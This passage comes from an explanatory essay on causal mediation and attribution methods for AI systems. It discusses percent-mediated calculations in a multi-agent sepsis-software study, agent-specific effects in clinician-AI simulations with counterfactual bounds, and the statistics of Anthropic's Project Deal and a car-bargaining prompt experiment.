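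For JOBS II, the standard method gives a small but statistically significant indirect effect of −0.016 on a depression scale from one to five. When Imai, Keele and Tingley allow the effect to differ between treated and untreated workers, it reaches zero at ρ = −0.165 for the treated and ρ = −0.245 for the untreated. The confidence intervals already include zero at ρ = −0.06 and ρ = −0.09, respectively. In another study the effect disappears only at ρ = 0.48, so a weaker hidden cause would overturn the JOBS II result. There is no general threshold for a safe value of ρ, and the judgement depends on what else might plausibly connect the mediator to the outcome.

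Many studies report a single "percent mediated" without such an analysis. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example, and it reports enough detail to show how unstable the number is. The study compared single AI agents with teams of agents built on the same model. The cause was how the agents were organised, so the study doesn't measure the influence of preferences, but the arithmetic is the same.

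In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Across 1,054 runs with six forms of organisation and five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than the basic team. The researchers then added three variables to their regression, one at a time: whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had discovered harm, and whether any had attempted a fix. The single agents' advantage shrank to 0.184, then 0.168, then 0.039. The researchers calculated that these behaviours mediated (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 = 84% of the difference.

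The same calculation gave very different results elsewhere in the study. A "safety lead" is an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. All differences in the table are relative to the basic team.

| Task | Change to the team | Models | Difference in safety score | Difference after adding the behaviours | Percent mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | single agent | all five | 0.241 | 0.039 | 84% |
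| Sepsis | safety document | all five | 0.152 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Sepsis | safety lead | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.159 | −0.078 | 149% |
| Sepsis | group chat | Opus 4.6 | −0.028 | −0.104 | −270% |
| News recommender | single agent | all five | 0.124 | 0.104 | 16% |
| News recommender | safety lead | all five | 0.015 | −0.002 | 111% |

A percentage above 100 means that the difference changed sign once the behaviours entered the regression. The −270% comes from dividing by a total difference of −0.028, and the 111% from dividing by 0.015. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the percentages are unstable when the total is small. Odd results can also occur when the total isn't small, as in the permit office with 30% overlap, where the path P → A → Y would account for −50% of the effect.

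The 84% figure is less solid than it looks, because it depends on sequential ignorability. The researchers assigned the forms of organisation at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so they say that the total effects are causal and the mediated shares are not. In their regression, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 0.176 lower, with testing and attempted fixes held constant. This suggests confounding, since discovering a fault is unlikely to make a program worse. More likely, bad programs give agents more faults to discover.

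The measurement may have added to the problem, because a language model labelled the behaviours from transcripts after being given each run's final score. The researchers instructed it to mark a behaviour only if it could quote evidence, but the score could still have influenced its labels. A parallel design would add a second set of runs in which the researchers assigned the testing and fixing at random, instead of observing which teams did them.

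### One society and few changes of preference

All of these methods compare many units, and most assume that one unit's treatment has no effect on another's outcome. For JOBS II, Imai, Keele and Tingley suggest that researchers make sure participants don't come from the same household. Public preferences are much harder to separate, because residents of neighbouring towns read the same newspapers, councils copy one another's budgets, and one vendor may supply the AI system to all the towns. Any mistake in that system would then affect every town, and fifty towns may provide little more information than one.

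A country as a whole has one public and one government. The public's preferences on a given question may shift only a few times in a generation, and each shift comes with elections, recessions and new technology that could affect policy on their own. An agency that decides 10,000 cases before such a shift and 10,000 after it has a large sample of decisions but only one change of preference. Replay can measure the AI's response to that change very precisely, but it can't show what policy the country would have had if opinion had stayed the same.

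Even if towns are fully independent and researchers can randomise their preferences, the small number of towns remains a problem. With ten towns under each preference and a chance of enactment near one half, the standard error of the total effect is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 0.22. The councillors' route in the bus budget contributed 0.104, less than half that standard error. The study would need 200 towns under each preference to reduce the standard error of the total effect to 0.05, even before dividing that effect among routes.

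The prospects are better when an AI acts for individuals. Each person has their own preference, and researchers can assign different instructions to thousands of AI delegates and replay each one. But if the delegates deal with one another, one person's instructions can change another person's outcome, so researchers have to compare whole negotiations or groups rather than individuals.

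## A clinician and an AI treating the same patient

A simulation removes many of these obstacles, because researchers can run it as often as they like and know how every decision-maker in it chooses. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a hospital in which a clinician and an AI system treat the same patient for sepsis, to find out how much of an action's effect comes through the other party's responses. They studied the effect of a single treatment decision, not a change in anyone's preferences, but their definitions also apply to other causes.

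The patient's condition consists of heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose. One patient in five has diabetes. In each round, the AI proposes one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician accepts the proposal or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

Both decision-makers are computer programs. The researchers computed the clinician's choices from the simulator's true probabilities and the AI's from slightly altered ones, in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors worse. As a result, the AI proposes vasopressors less often than the clinician would. On their own, the two programs fail about equally often, but the clinician's patients tend to go home sooner. A single number, the clinician's *trust*, determines how often the AI's proposals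 stand, and it doesn't vary with the patient's condition. Real clinicians presumably step in more often when a proposal looks dangerous.

### Where path-specific effects go wrong

In a hypothetical case with two rounds, the AI proposes antibiotics in both, the clinician lets each proposal stand, and the patient then dies. If the AI had proposed ventilation in round one, the patient would have lived. How much of that difference in outcome would have come through the clinician?

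With only one round, we can answer the question with a path-specific effect. We keep the AI's actual proposal, antibiotics, but let the clinician respond as if it had proposed ventilation. With two rounds, the obvious extension is to do the same in round one and keep the AI's second proposal as it was.

But suppose this clinician ignores the AI's proposals and takes over only when a patient becomes critical. Ventilation would have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure, and she would have saved the patient with vasopressors. The path-specific effect misses this because it is calculated as if she saw a proposal of ventilation while the patient's body still reacted to antibiotics. The patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, so she never takes over, and the measured effect through her is zero, as it is for every clinician who looks only at the patient.

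Letting the patient's body react to the ventilation as well could fix this, but it creates another problem. If ventilation is the better treatment, the patient survives, and the revised measure shows a positive effect through the clinician even if the clinician never overrides anything.

### The agent-specific effect

Triantafyllou and colleagues' solution compares three versions of the case:

- the *actual* history, in which the AI proposes antibiotics
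- the *changed* history, in which it proposes ventilation in round one and everyone responds as they naturally would
- the *combined* history, in which the AI makes all its actual proposals, but the clinician makes the choices that she would have made in the changed history

The *agent-specific effect* through the clinician is the chance of success in the combined history minus the chance in the actual one. More generally, let a* be the actual action and a the alternative. D_N stands for the later decisions of the chosen agents N, and D_R for those of the rest. Then

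ASE_N = E[Y(a*, D_N(a), D_R(a*))] − E[Y(a*)].

A clinician who never overrides the AI makes the same choices in the actual and changed histories, so the effect through her is zero, as it should be. The clinician who takes over in emergencies would give vasopressors in round two of the changed history. In the combined history, the patient therefore gets antibiotics and then vasopressors, and if that would have saved the patient, the effect through the clinician is positive. An ordinary path-specific effect can't represent this because it uses only two versions of events.

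In the combined history, the clinician gives vasopressors for a fall in blood pressure that never happens in that history. No sensible clinician would do this, and no hospital could arrange it. The agent-specific effect measures what her changed *actions* would have achieved for the actual patient, not what her judgement would have achieved if she had been responding to that patient.

### Why records are not enough

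Agent-specific effects also have the recanting witness problem. Changing the first treatment changes the patient's condition in the next round. The effect requires the clinician's later choices to respond to this changed condition while the patient's own recovery continues from the actual one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that neither the data nor experiments on the system can identify the effect when the outcome comes more than one time step after the action.

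They solve this by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means that a variable's value never falls as its random term rises if its inputs stay the same. For conditions or treatments, this assumption is meaningful only once someone has put the possible values in order.

The following hypothetical probabilities show what this does:

| Treatment | Patient gets worse | Patient stays stable | Patient gets better |
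|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ventilation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose a patient received antibiotics and got worse, and we want to know what would have happened with ventilation. The random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the conditions are ordered as worse, stable, better. With antibiotics, a patient gets worse if the number is at most 0.5, so this patient's number was between 0 and 0.5. With ventilation, a patient gets worse if the number is at most 0.2 and stays stable if it is between 0.2 and 0.5. This patient would therefore have had a 40% chance of getting worse, a 60% chance of staying stable, and no chance of getting better.

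If the order is instead stable, worse, better, a patient who got worse on antibiotics must have had a number between 0.3 and 0.8. With ventilation, numbers from 0.3 to 0.5 mean worse and higher ones mean better, so the same patient would have had a 60% chance of getting *better*.

Both answers fit the table perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, for any set of probabilities and any ordering, some noise-monotonic model reproduces the probabilities exactly. So we can't use ordinary records to refute the assumption or to determine which ordering is right. The categories "worse", "stable" and "better" have a natural order, but it is less obvious whether vasopressors come before or after ventilation.

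### Estimating the effect

Once someone has chosen the orderings, the estimate for a recorded case takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of random numbers that would have produced exactly the recorded history.
2. Run the case with these numbers and the alternative action, and write down what the clinician does afterwards.
3. Run it again with the same numbers, but with the actual first action, the AI's recorded later proposals and the clinician's choices from step 2.
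4. Check whether the patient survives.

After many repetitions of this procedure, the estimate is the share of runs that succeed minus the actual outcome, which is 0 if the patient died. It is unbiased if the model's probabilities are correct and noise monotonicity holds with the chosen orderings.

Unlike an AI system, a clinician has no random seed to save for a replay, so the researcher has to infer the clinician's random numbers from what happened.

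### What the simulation found

The researchers generated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. For each failure, they considered every alternative action by the AI or the clinician, and kept those that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. This left 9,197 actions. Success here means only that the patient would not have died in the round in which they did. Each estimate used 100 samples, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 near the threshold, so some actions probably passed it by luck.

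On average, the effect of the AI's actions through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every proposal. The path-specific effect used for comparison was wrongly still positive at that point. The effect of the clinician's actions through the AI rose with trust. It was correctly zero when the clinician replaced every proposal, but the path-specific effect was again wrongly nonzero.

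At a trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician exceeded 0.75 for close to 40% of the selected AI actions. In those cases, the clinician's changed choices alone would probably have kept the patient alive, even if the AI's proposals had not changed.

The researchers selected failures that a single different action would very likely have prevented, so the 40% does not describe AI proposals in general. An effect of 0.75 through the clinician also does not limit the effect of everything else to a few hundredths, because the two routes may be able to substitute for each other.

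Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. That works in the simulation, where trust is the only reason for accepting a proposal. A real clinician may accept nine proposals out of ten because she trusts the system or because she reached the same conclusions herself.

### When the ordering is wrong

Nobody knows the true causal model of the sepsis simulator, so the researchers tested their method on a simpler problem whose causal model they knew. Six agents move through a network in four steps, going up, down or straight ahead, and succeed if two of them end at each of the three exits. Agent 1 moves at random 5% of the time, agent 2 10% of the time, and so on up to 30% for agent 6. The researchers selected 854 alternative actions from 500 failed attempts and calculated each action's effect through all 31 combinations of agents.

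They first gave the method wrong estimates of how often each agent moves at random. When these estimates were off by up to five percentage points, the results remained reasonably accurate, especially when the true effect was small. They then gave it the wrong order for the three moves, which could cause large errors in the results.

One wrong ordering, the exact reverse of the correct one, caused little error. This is because replacing every random number u with 1 − u turns a model that is monotonic in one order into a model that is monotonic in the reverse order, without changing its counterfactuals. With three possible moves, only the choice of middle move matters. The small error under the reversed ordering presumably came from sampling.

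For the sepsis simulation, the researchers repeated the analysis with five more randomly chosen sets of orderings and found the same trends as trust varied. This is good evidence for the trends but weaker evidence for the results for individual patients, because errors in single cases can cancel in an average over thousands. Someone investigating one death would need an accurate figure for that patient.

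### Ranges instead of an ordering

Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, derive the full range of answers compatible with the probabilities and a complete record of one case, without choosing an ordering. In the example above, half of all patients get worse on antibiotics and half get better on ventilation, but these could be the same people or entirely different ones. So the chance that this patient would have got better is anywhere from 0 to 100%.

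The range is often narrower. In one of Zhou and Sun's examples, a cause affects an outcome through a mediator, and all three occurred. The mediator has a probability of 0.6 with the cause and 0.3 without it. The outcome has a probability of 0.8 with the mediator and 0.2 without it. The chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause then lies between 0.375 and 1.

Assuming monotonicity gives exactly 0.375, the bottom of the range. Zhou and Sun prove that the assumption always gives the bottom of the range when every variable is a yes-or-no event, all the events occurred, and the probabilities are consistent with monotonicity. An inquiry that assumes monotonicity in such a case will report the smallest effect consistent with the evidence, which would favor whoever took the action. In a larger example with two mediators, the range runs from 0.200 to 1.000. It narrows to between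 0.200 and 0.452 if neither the mediators nor the outcome could have been higher without the cause than they were.

For decisions over many rounds, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates ranges over all compatible causal models that meet two weaker conditions, monotonicity and stability. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. Stability means that the outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Without such conditions, the ranges tend to be wide or even run from 0 to 1, and they compound from round to round.

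*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) replaces the single fixed ordering with a learned model that researchers can invert to recover the random terms from the data. In its tests, methods that assume monotonicity worked well when the assumption was slightly wrong, and less well as reversals became common. Inversion is harder to apply to a clinician's decisions, because many values of the random term lead to the same decision to override.

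### Dividing an effect of 0.82

In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the whole effect of an action, including the part that runs through the patient's body. In their example, the AI recommends ventilation at step 10, the clinician follows it, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

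They first keep ventilation as the treatment at step 10 but switch all later decisions by the clinician and the AI to what they would have been after vasopressors. This raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.374. Then switching the treatment at step 10 to vasopressors raises it by another 0.446, to 0.82. They therefore attribute 45.6% of the effect to later decisions and 54.4% to the patient's condition.

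As with the bus budget, the percentages depend on which route switches first. Here, any part of the effect that requires both the new treatment and the new decisions counts towards the patient's condition.

The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, and the AI receives the larger part. They suggest using this split to assign blame. The clinician could be expected to foresee how vasopressors would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond, and would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The AI's later proposals therefore account for the other 26.5%, or about 0.22 of the 0.82, and the clinician's own later decisions account for the rest of the 0.374, about 0.16.

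A different rule divides the 0.446 among the patient's conditions at different times. Each step's share is proportional to how much its random events contribute to the uncertainty about this part of the effect. In the example, almost all of it goes to step 13. Across 437 other cases, a few steps usually received most of the total. The shares show investigators which moments they need to reconstruct carefully, but don't measure how much harm was done at those moments. The rule can't divide the effect in a system without randomness.

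### A planner with no share

In a second simulation in the same paper, a language model, Llama 2, acts as planner for two software agents and tells them what to do. The agents fetch coloured objects from boxes and deliver them for rewards. In the actual run, both agents collect pink objects as instructed. The researchers then make the second agent disobey and take a green one. In response, the planner sends that agent to the green delivery point.

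The Shapley value assigns the whole effect through later decisions to the second agent. The first agent gets none of it because its behavior would have been the same anyway. The planner also gets none, even though its new instruction sent the second agent somewhere else. Planners can't move objects, so changing the planner's instructions while holding everyone else's movements fixed doesn't change the reward.

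When the researchers instead change the planner's instruction to "take the green object", the total effect is the same, but all of it runs through the second agent's decisions and none directly through the environment.

Agent-specific effects therefore attribute an outcome to whoever acts on the world last. This is reasonable for asking whose actions mattered, but it can miss an adviser's influence. If an AI system only advises officials, who carry out every decision, the agent-specific effect through the AI is zero however closely the officials follow its advice.

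### A preference as the cause

The three histories still make sense if the first event is a change in what the patient wants, such as a new preference to avoid mechanical ventilation. In the changed history everyone responds to the new wish, in the actual history everyone responds to the old one, and in the combined history only the chosen decision-makers act as they would under the new wish. Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a more general effect that allows any variable as the cause, and prove that noise monotonicity is enough to identify it for a recorded case.

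However, the division between decisions and the patient's condition would become trivial. Vasopressors act on the body directly, but a preference can change blood pressure only when someone acts on it. The whole effect runs through decisions, as it did for the planner's instruction, so no further effect remains once all the decision-makers have switched to their new choices. The only remaining question is whose decisions the effect runs through.

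The answer can depend on how the researcher records the decisions. Suppose the patient's new wish appears only in a file that the AI reads. The AI proposes medication instead of ventilation, and a clinician who hasn't seen the file accepts the proposal, as she accepts every other. If we record her decision as "accept", it is the same under both preferences, and the whole effect runs through the AI. If we record it as "order medication", her decision has changed, and the agent-specific effect runs entirely through her. Under both descriptions the events are the same, and the influence is AI-routed as defined earlier, because the wish reached her only through the AI's output. To measure AI-routed influence, a researcher has to trace how the preference reached each decision-maker, which the agent-specific effect alone doesn't do.

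Survival was an obvious measure of success in the simulation, but whether the patient was ventilated would be a better outcome variable here, because a patient who refuses ventilation may accept a greater risk of dying. Unlike a treatment that happens once, a preference also persists. The patient may repeat it to each new doctor, and the AI may read it again in every round, so the researcher must say whether the hypothetical change affects one conversation or the entire stay.

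A change in public preference, such as growing opposition to ventilation near the end of life, would reach every ward at once. It could alter hospital rules, the AI's settings and clinicians' training before any given patient arrived. Reconstructing a single patient's random numbers would not show how those rules came about.

### What a real hospital lacks

The simulator gives the researchers the probability of every change in the patient's condition after each treatment. It also lets them check what the clinician program would do in a situation that never arose. It records everything, and no hidden cause affects both a decision and its result. But it doesn't show how one patient's actual and counterfactual outcomes are linked, so the researchers had to assume noise monotonicity.

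A hospital has to estimate the probabilities from its patients' data. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) describe how small differences in these estimates can change the conclusion. Using a model of sepsis treatment, a hospital might find that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome. With slightly different probabilities, which the same data also support, the patient would have done badly anyway. The researchers replace each estimated probability with an interval and calculate the counterfactual range over all the models those intervals allow. They then search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have produced the desired outcome in all of them. The hospital no longer gets a single percentage, but its claim is more likely to hold up if disputed.

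The AI's part in a real case is becoming easier to study. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that holds the conversation before a decision fixed, samples different messages from one agent, and compares the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a language-model agent's run and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Because it draws new random numbers, it estimates what tends to follow from a step, not exactly what would have happened in that run. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of one agent's actions and lets the others adapt within a learned causal model. This gives the agent's total effect, including effects that pass through the other agents, but does not separate the routes.

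These methods require a record of who did what, and real systems often don't keep one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that passes a task to an agent B, which uses a third-party tool to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's request, but not that A started the task or how B came to use that tool. An analyst with only this log would draw a causal graph that starts at B and omits any preference that entered through A's user.

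## AI agents that bargain for their owners

An owner who lets an AI agent bargain for them has less to do than the clinician in the sepsis simulation. The owner tells the agent beforehand what they want, and the agent does the bargaining. Such an agent is a *delegate*, and its owner is its *principal*.

Two experiments with delegates seem to conflict on what affects owners' outcomes. In one, outcomes depended on which AI model did the bargaining, and the owners' instructions on how to bargain had no clear effect. In the other, the text of the instructions explained most of the variation in outcomes, and better models made little difference.

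### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran in December 2025 with 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Owners couldn't step in, and the agents never checked back with them.

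Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and interviews. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Owners learned only after a final survey that Run A was the real one, then brought in their goods and exchanged them. The agents in Run A had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

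In Runs B and C, owners were randomly assigned a model, while their wishes and instructions stayed the same. The difference in results between the models therefore measures the AI's own influence. Owners completed an average of 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, in markets where the average person made about five. This estimate compares each person with themselves, so differences in what people had to sell or how well they wrote their instructions can't explain it.

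Opus also got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price in all four markets was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that its results resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which language-model agents haggled over consumer products.

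The price figures are less reliable than the number of deals, because only items that sold have a price, and those items were not a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures might overstate the model's effect on prices if Opus agents found better opportunities. An agent that finds a keener buyer helps its owner without necessarily bargaining any better.

One owner's gain in price is another owner's loss. In Anthropic's regression, the seller's advantage of $2.68 and the buyer's advantage of $2.45 nearly cancel when both sides have Opus, so the price of a given item is only $0.23 higher than if both had Haiku. The result therefore doesn't mean that upgrading everyone would make everyone better off on price.

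The average prices suggest that the advantage may depend on who is on the other side. The blogger dgallitelli reports them from the study's technical appendix:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Opus sellers got $4.49 more on average than Haiku sellers when the buyer was Haiku, but $0.21 less when the buyer was Opus. This could be an interaction like the one in the bus budget, where the councillors and the AI system each had more effect when the other was in favour. It could also be because the averages cover different items, as the Opus sellers who met Haiku buyers may have had more expensive things to sell. Anthropic's regression compares the same items, but it can't show whether there is an interaction because it assumes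 that the effects of the seller's and buyer's models add up.

The table also allows a rough check on how much chance affects a whole market. Runs A and D had the same owners, goods, instructions and models, but agents made 186 deals in Run A and 232 in Run D, about a quarter more. The figure for Run D is the total of 782 deals across all four runs, minus Run A's 186 and the 364 that the table accounts for in Runs B and C.

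### Did the owners notice?

After the trading, owners ranked the bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold in the four runs. Twenty-eight owners had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus bundle while 11 preferred their Haiku bundle, a split that could easily be due to chance. Owners also rated how fair each deal was on a scale where 4 meant equally fair to both sides. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

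Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. That is plausible, and these owners had a better chance to notice than most customers would, since they saw the results of all four runs. But with only 28 people, the usual test could detect a difference only if at least 20 preferred Opus. Owners rated their satisfaction with Opus deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the published p-value implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The survey therefore rules out a large difference in satisfaction, but owners may have noticed a moderate one.

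### Asking prices and bargaining style

About 41% of owners asked their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli's summary. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for $6.04 more on average (p = 0.052). However, these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. An owner's toughness could therefore have affected the sale price by two routes, the asking price Q that the owner gave the agent and the bargaining style S that the owner asked it to use. Writing 1 for a tough owner and 0 for a mild one, the two path-specific effects are

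- through the asking price: E[Y(Q(1), S(0))] − E[Y(Q(0), S(0))]
- through the bargaining style: E[Y(Q(0), S(1))] − E[Y(Q(0), S(0))]

To isolate the effect of style, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between an owner's minimum price and asking price the agent captured. If an owner would accept $10 for a lamp and asks for $20, a sale at $16 captures 60% of the gap. On this measure, the advantage of aggressive sellers shrank from $6.04 to about $0.95 (p = 0.275). The usual "percent mediated" calculation would then attribute (6.04 − 0.95) / 6.04 = 84% of the effect to the asking price.

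The 84% is flawed even as arithmetic because its two figures come from regressions with different outcomes, the sale price in the first and the fraction of the gap captured in the second. An owner with the same $10 minimum who asks for $30 and gets $20 captures only 50% of the gap but earns $4 more.

The larger problem is that nobody assigned asking prices at random. People who wanted aggressive agents may have been selling more valuable goods, such as snowboards rather than paperbacks. Their asking prices and sale prices would then both be higher, even if neither the asking price nor the style had any effect. The $26 gap in asking prices is more than twice the median sale price, so at least some of it probably reflects different goods.

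The comparison between models avoids this problem because the same item appeared in several markets, sometimes with an Opus seller and sometimes with a Haiku seller. Instructions cannot be compared this way because each item had one owner, who gave one interview, and the resulting instructions applied in all four markets.

Comparing only items with the same asking price can also bias the estimate. Suppose mild owners ask for what an item is worth, while tough owners ask for $10 more and have their agents bargain aggressively. The sale price is half the item's value plus 0.3 times the asking price, and an aggressive style adds $3. If two items both have an asking price of $40, the mild owner's item is worth $40 and sells for 20 + 12 = $32, while the tough owner's item is worth $30 and sells for 15 + 12 + 3 = $30. An aggressive style then appears to lower the sale price by $2, when it actually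 raises it by $3. Adjusting for the owner's minimum price may reduce this bias, since that price partly reflects the item's value. But the same owner chose both prices in the same interview, so the minimum price may also reflect how tough the owner is.

The label "aggressive" may also be inaccurate. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge whether each owner had asked for aggressive bargaining. The interviews also contained the asking prices, and a high price may have made an owner seem more aggressive. Labeling errors unrelated to price would mix the two groups and tend to make any real difference between them look smaller.

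Owners did not fully control the asking price either. Opus asked for $60 for one owner's lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku asked for $40 and sold it for $35. The owner and the interview were the same, so some of Opus's advantage may come from asking for more.

### What 69 people can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant may still be compatible with a sizeable effect. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from Anthropic's published estimates and p-values.

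| Comparison | Estimated effect on price | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.3 to +$5.1 |
| Aggressive seller, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.8 to +$2.7 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.4 to −$0.5 |
| Aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.3 to +$4.5 |

If the adjustment for asking prices is sound, the study rules out that an aggressive style earned sellers an extra $5 per item, but not that it earned them $2.68, the estimated benefit of having Opus. For buyers, aggressive instructions may have saved more than having Opus did. The estimated effects of model and style don't differ significantly from each other for either buyers or sellers.

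dgallitelli concludes that prompting an agent to bargain harder is a placebo, and Anthropic says more cautiously that model quality mattered much more in this experiment. The figures support neither conclusion very well. They show that the model affected prices and leave open whether the style did. The four markets don't help much here, because they repeat the same 69 sets of instructions instead of adding new ones.

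A better test would be easy to set up, because researchers could change the asking price and the style separately in the system prompt. They could give a random half of the agents their owners' style instructions and the rest neutral ones, and independently raise half of the asking prices by 20%. The four combinations would show the effect of each route and any interaction between them. Only one market involved real goods, so researchers could run the test in the other three without affecting anyone's belongings.

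### The same goal with different authors

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, examined the people who write the instructions. Each participant wrote two prompts for AI agents that would bargain over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it, one for a buyer and one for a seller. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work with different prices and conditions, and participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting.

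The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off than no deal. At $19,500, the seller would gain $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither gained anything. Participants received a bonus of one dollar for every $1,000 that their two agents gained on average.

A summary by eLLMo, a company that builds AI personas, gives sample sizes of 299 for the agent negotiations and 304 for a comparison in which people bargained with each other. According to the summary, all the agents used the same model, and each met all the others in negotiations of up to 12 rounds. In the comparison, each person was either a buyer or a seller and bargained over the same car with one partner in real time.

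The researchers found that bargaining results varied at least as much among the agents as among the people, even though the agents were all built on one model. Some of this variation would occur even if everyone had written the same prompt, because language models choose their words partly at random. But results also depended systematically on who had written the prompt.

Imas and colleagues report in their slides that individual characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explain about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, and that embeddings of the instructions explain about 63%. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, so the 63% measures how well one can predict an agent's results from its instructions. Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, which can fit accidental patterns when there are only about 300 writers. The 63% is therefore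 much more impressive if it comes from predictions for writers whose data were not used to fit the statistical model.

The agents had no information about their authors' gender or personality, so those traits could affect the bargaining only through the text the authors wrote. Mediation studies usually have to estimate how much of an effect bypasses the mediator, but this design guarantees that the text mediates all of it.

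The evidence that prompts affect agents' results is experimental. If agents run on the same model and meet the same opponents, consistent differences between them must come from their prompts. The evidence linking the author's traits to the prompt is only correlational, because researchers can't assign personalities at random. People who score high on some trait may also be better educated or have more experience with AI, and either could explain why they write better prompts.

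The two percentages, 17% and 63%, describe variation between people, not shares of influence, and they overlap because the traits work through the text. The 46-percentage-point difference between them doesn't necessarily measure unobserved skill, since two equally skilled authors may happen to choose different tactics.

Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal, to gain as much from the car as possible. The differences between the people who wrote the prompts can't be AI-routed influence as defined earlier, because no preference changed. They show how a person's skill and character can affect a deal through an AI. A bonus of a dollar per $1,000 may not make someone who dislikes haggling write a ruthless prompt, so some differences in what people wanted may have remained. The design still removes differences in how much people need a car or can afford to pay.

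*Machine fluency* is the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals. It varied widely, and the characteristics of the people instructing the agents helped to predict it. Some of the effects associated with gender and personality were the reverse of those seen when people bargain with each other. A person who bargains well face to face may therefore do badly through an agent, even with the same goal and the same model.

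Machine fluency may also determine how much a change in preferences affects an outcome. Suppose that two sellers each get a better trade-in offer and now want $1,000 more for their car. The first has told the agent to calculate its lowest acceptable price from the trade-in value, and the agent's average sale price rises by $500, while the second has told it to "get a good price", and the average rises by only $100. The AI-routed influence is therefore five times as large for the first seller. These figures are hypothetical because the experiment never changed anyone's goal. Researchers could measure the effect by having the same people write prompts for two different trade-in values and rerunning the negotiations with each set of prompts.

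### Why the results differ

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding on instructions is in some tension with the car experiment. The two studies also differ on the effect of model quality, since Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference".

One reason may be that the two experiments measured the instructions differently. Project Deal used a yes-or-no label for whether the owner wanted aggressive bargaining. The other experiment used an embedding, which represents the whole text, including any rules about when to concede and what to offer first. Instructions could therefore matter a great deal even if the aggressive label explained almost nothing.

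The Project Deal interviews may also have made the owners' instructions more alike. Claude asked each person the relevant questions, so even an owner who had never written a prompt would tell the agent about prices and limits. In the car experiment, participants had to work out for themselves what an agent needed to know. Such interviews could be a practical way to reduce the disadvantage of people with low machine fluency, but neither experiment tested that.

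The bargaining also differed. The car agents had one thing to sell and mainly had to agree on a price, while the agents in Project Deal had to choose among hundreds of items and find someone interested, which gives a stronger model more opportunities to be useful.

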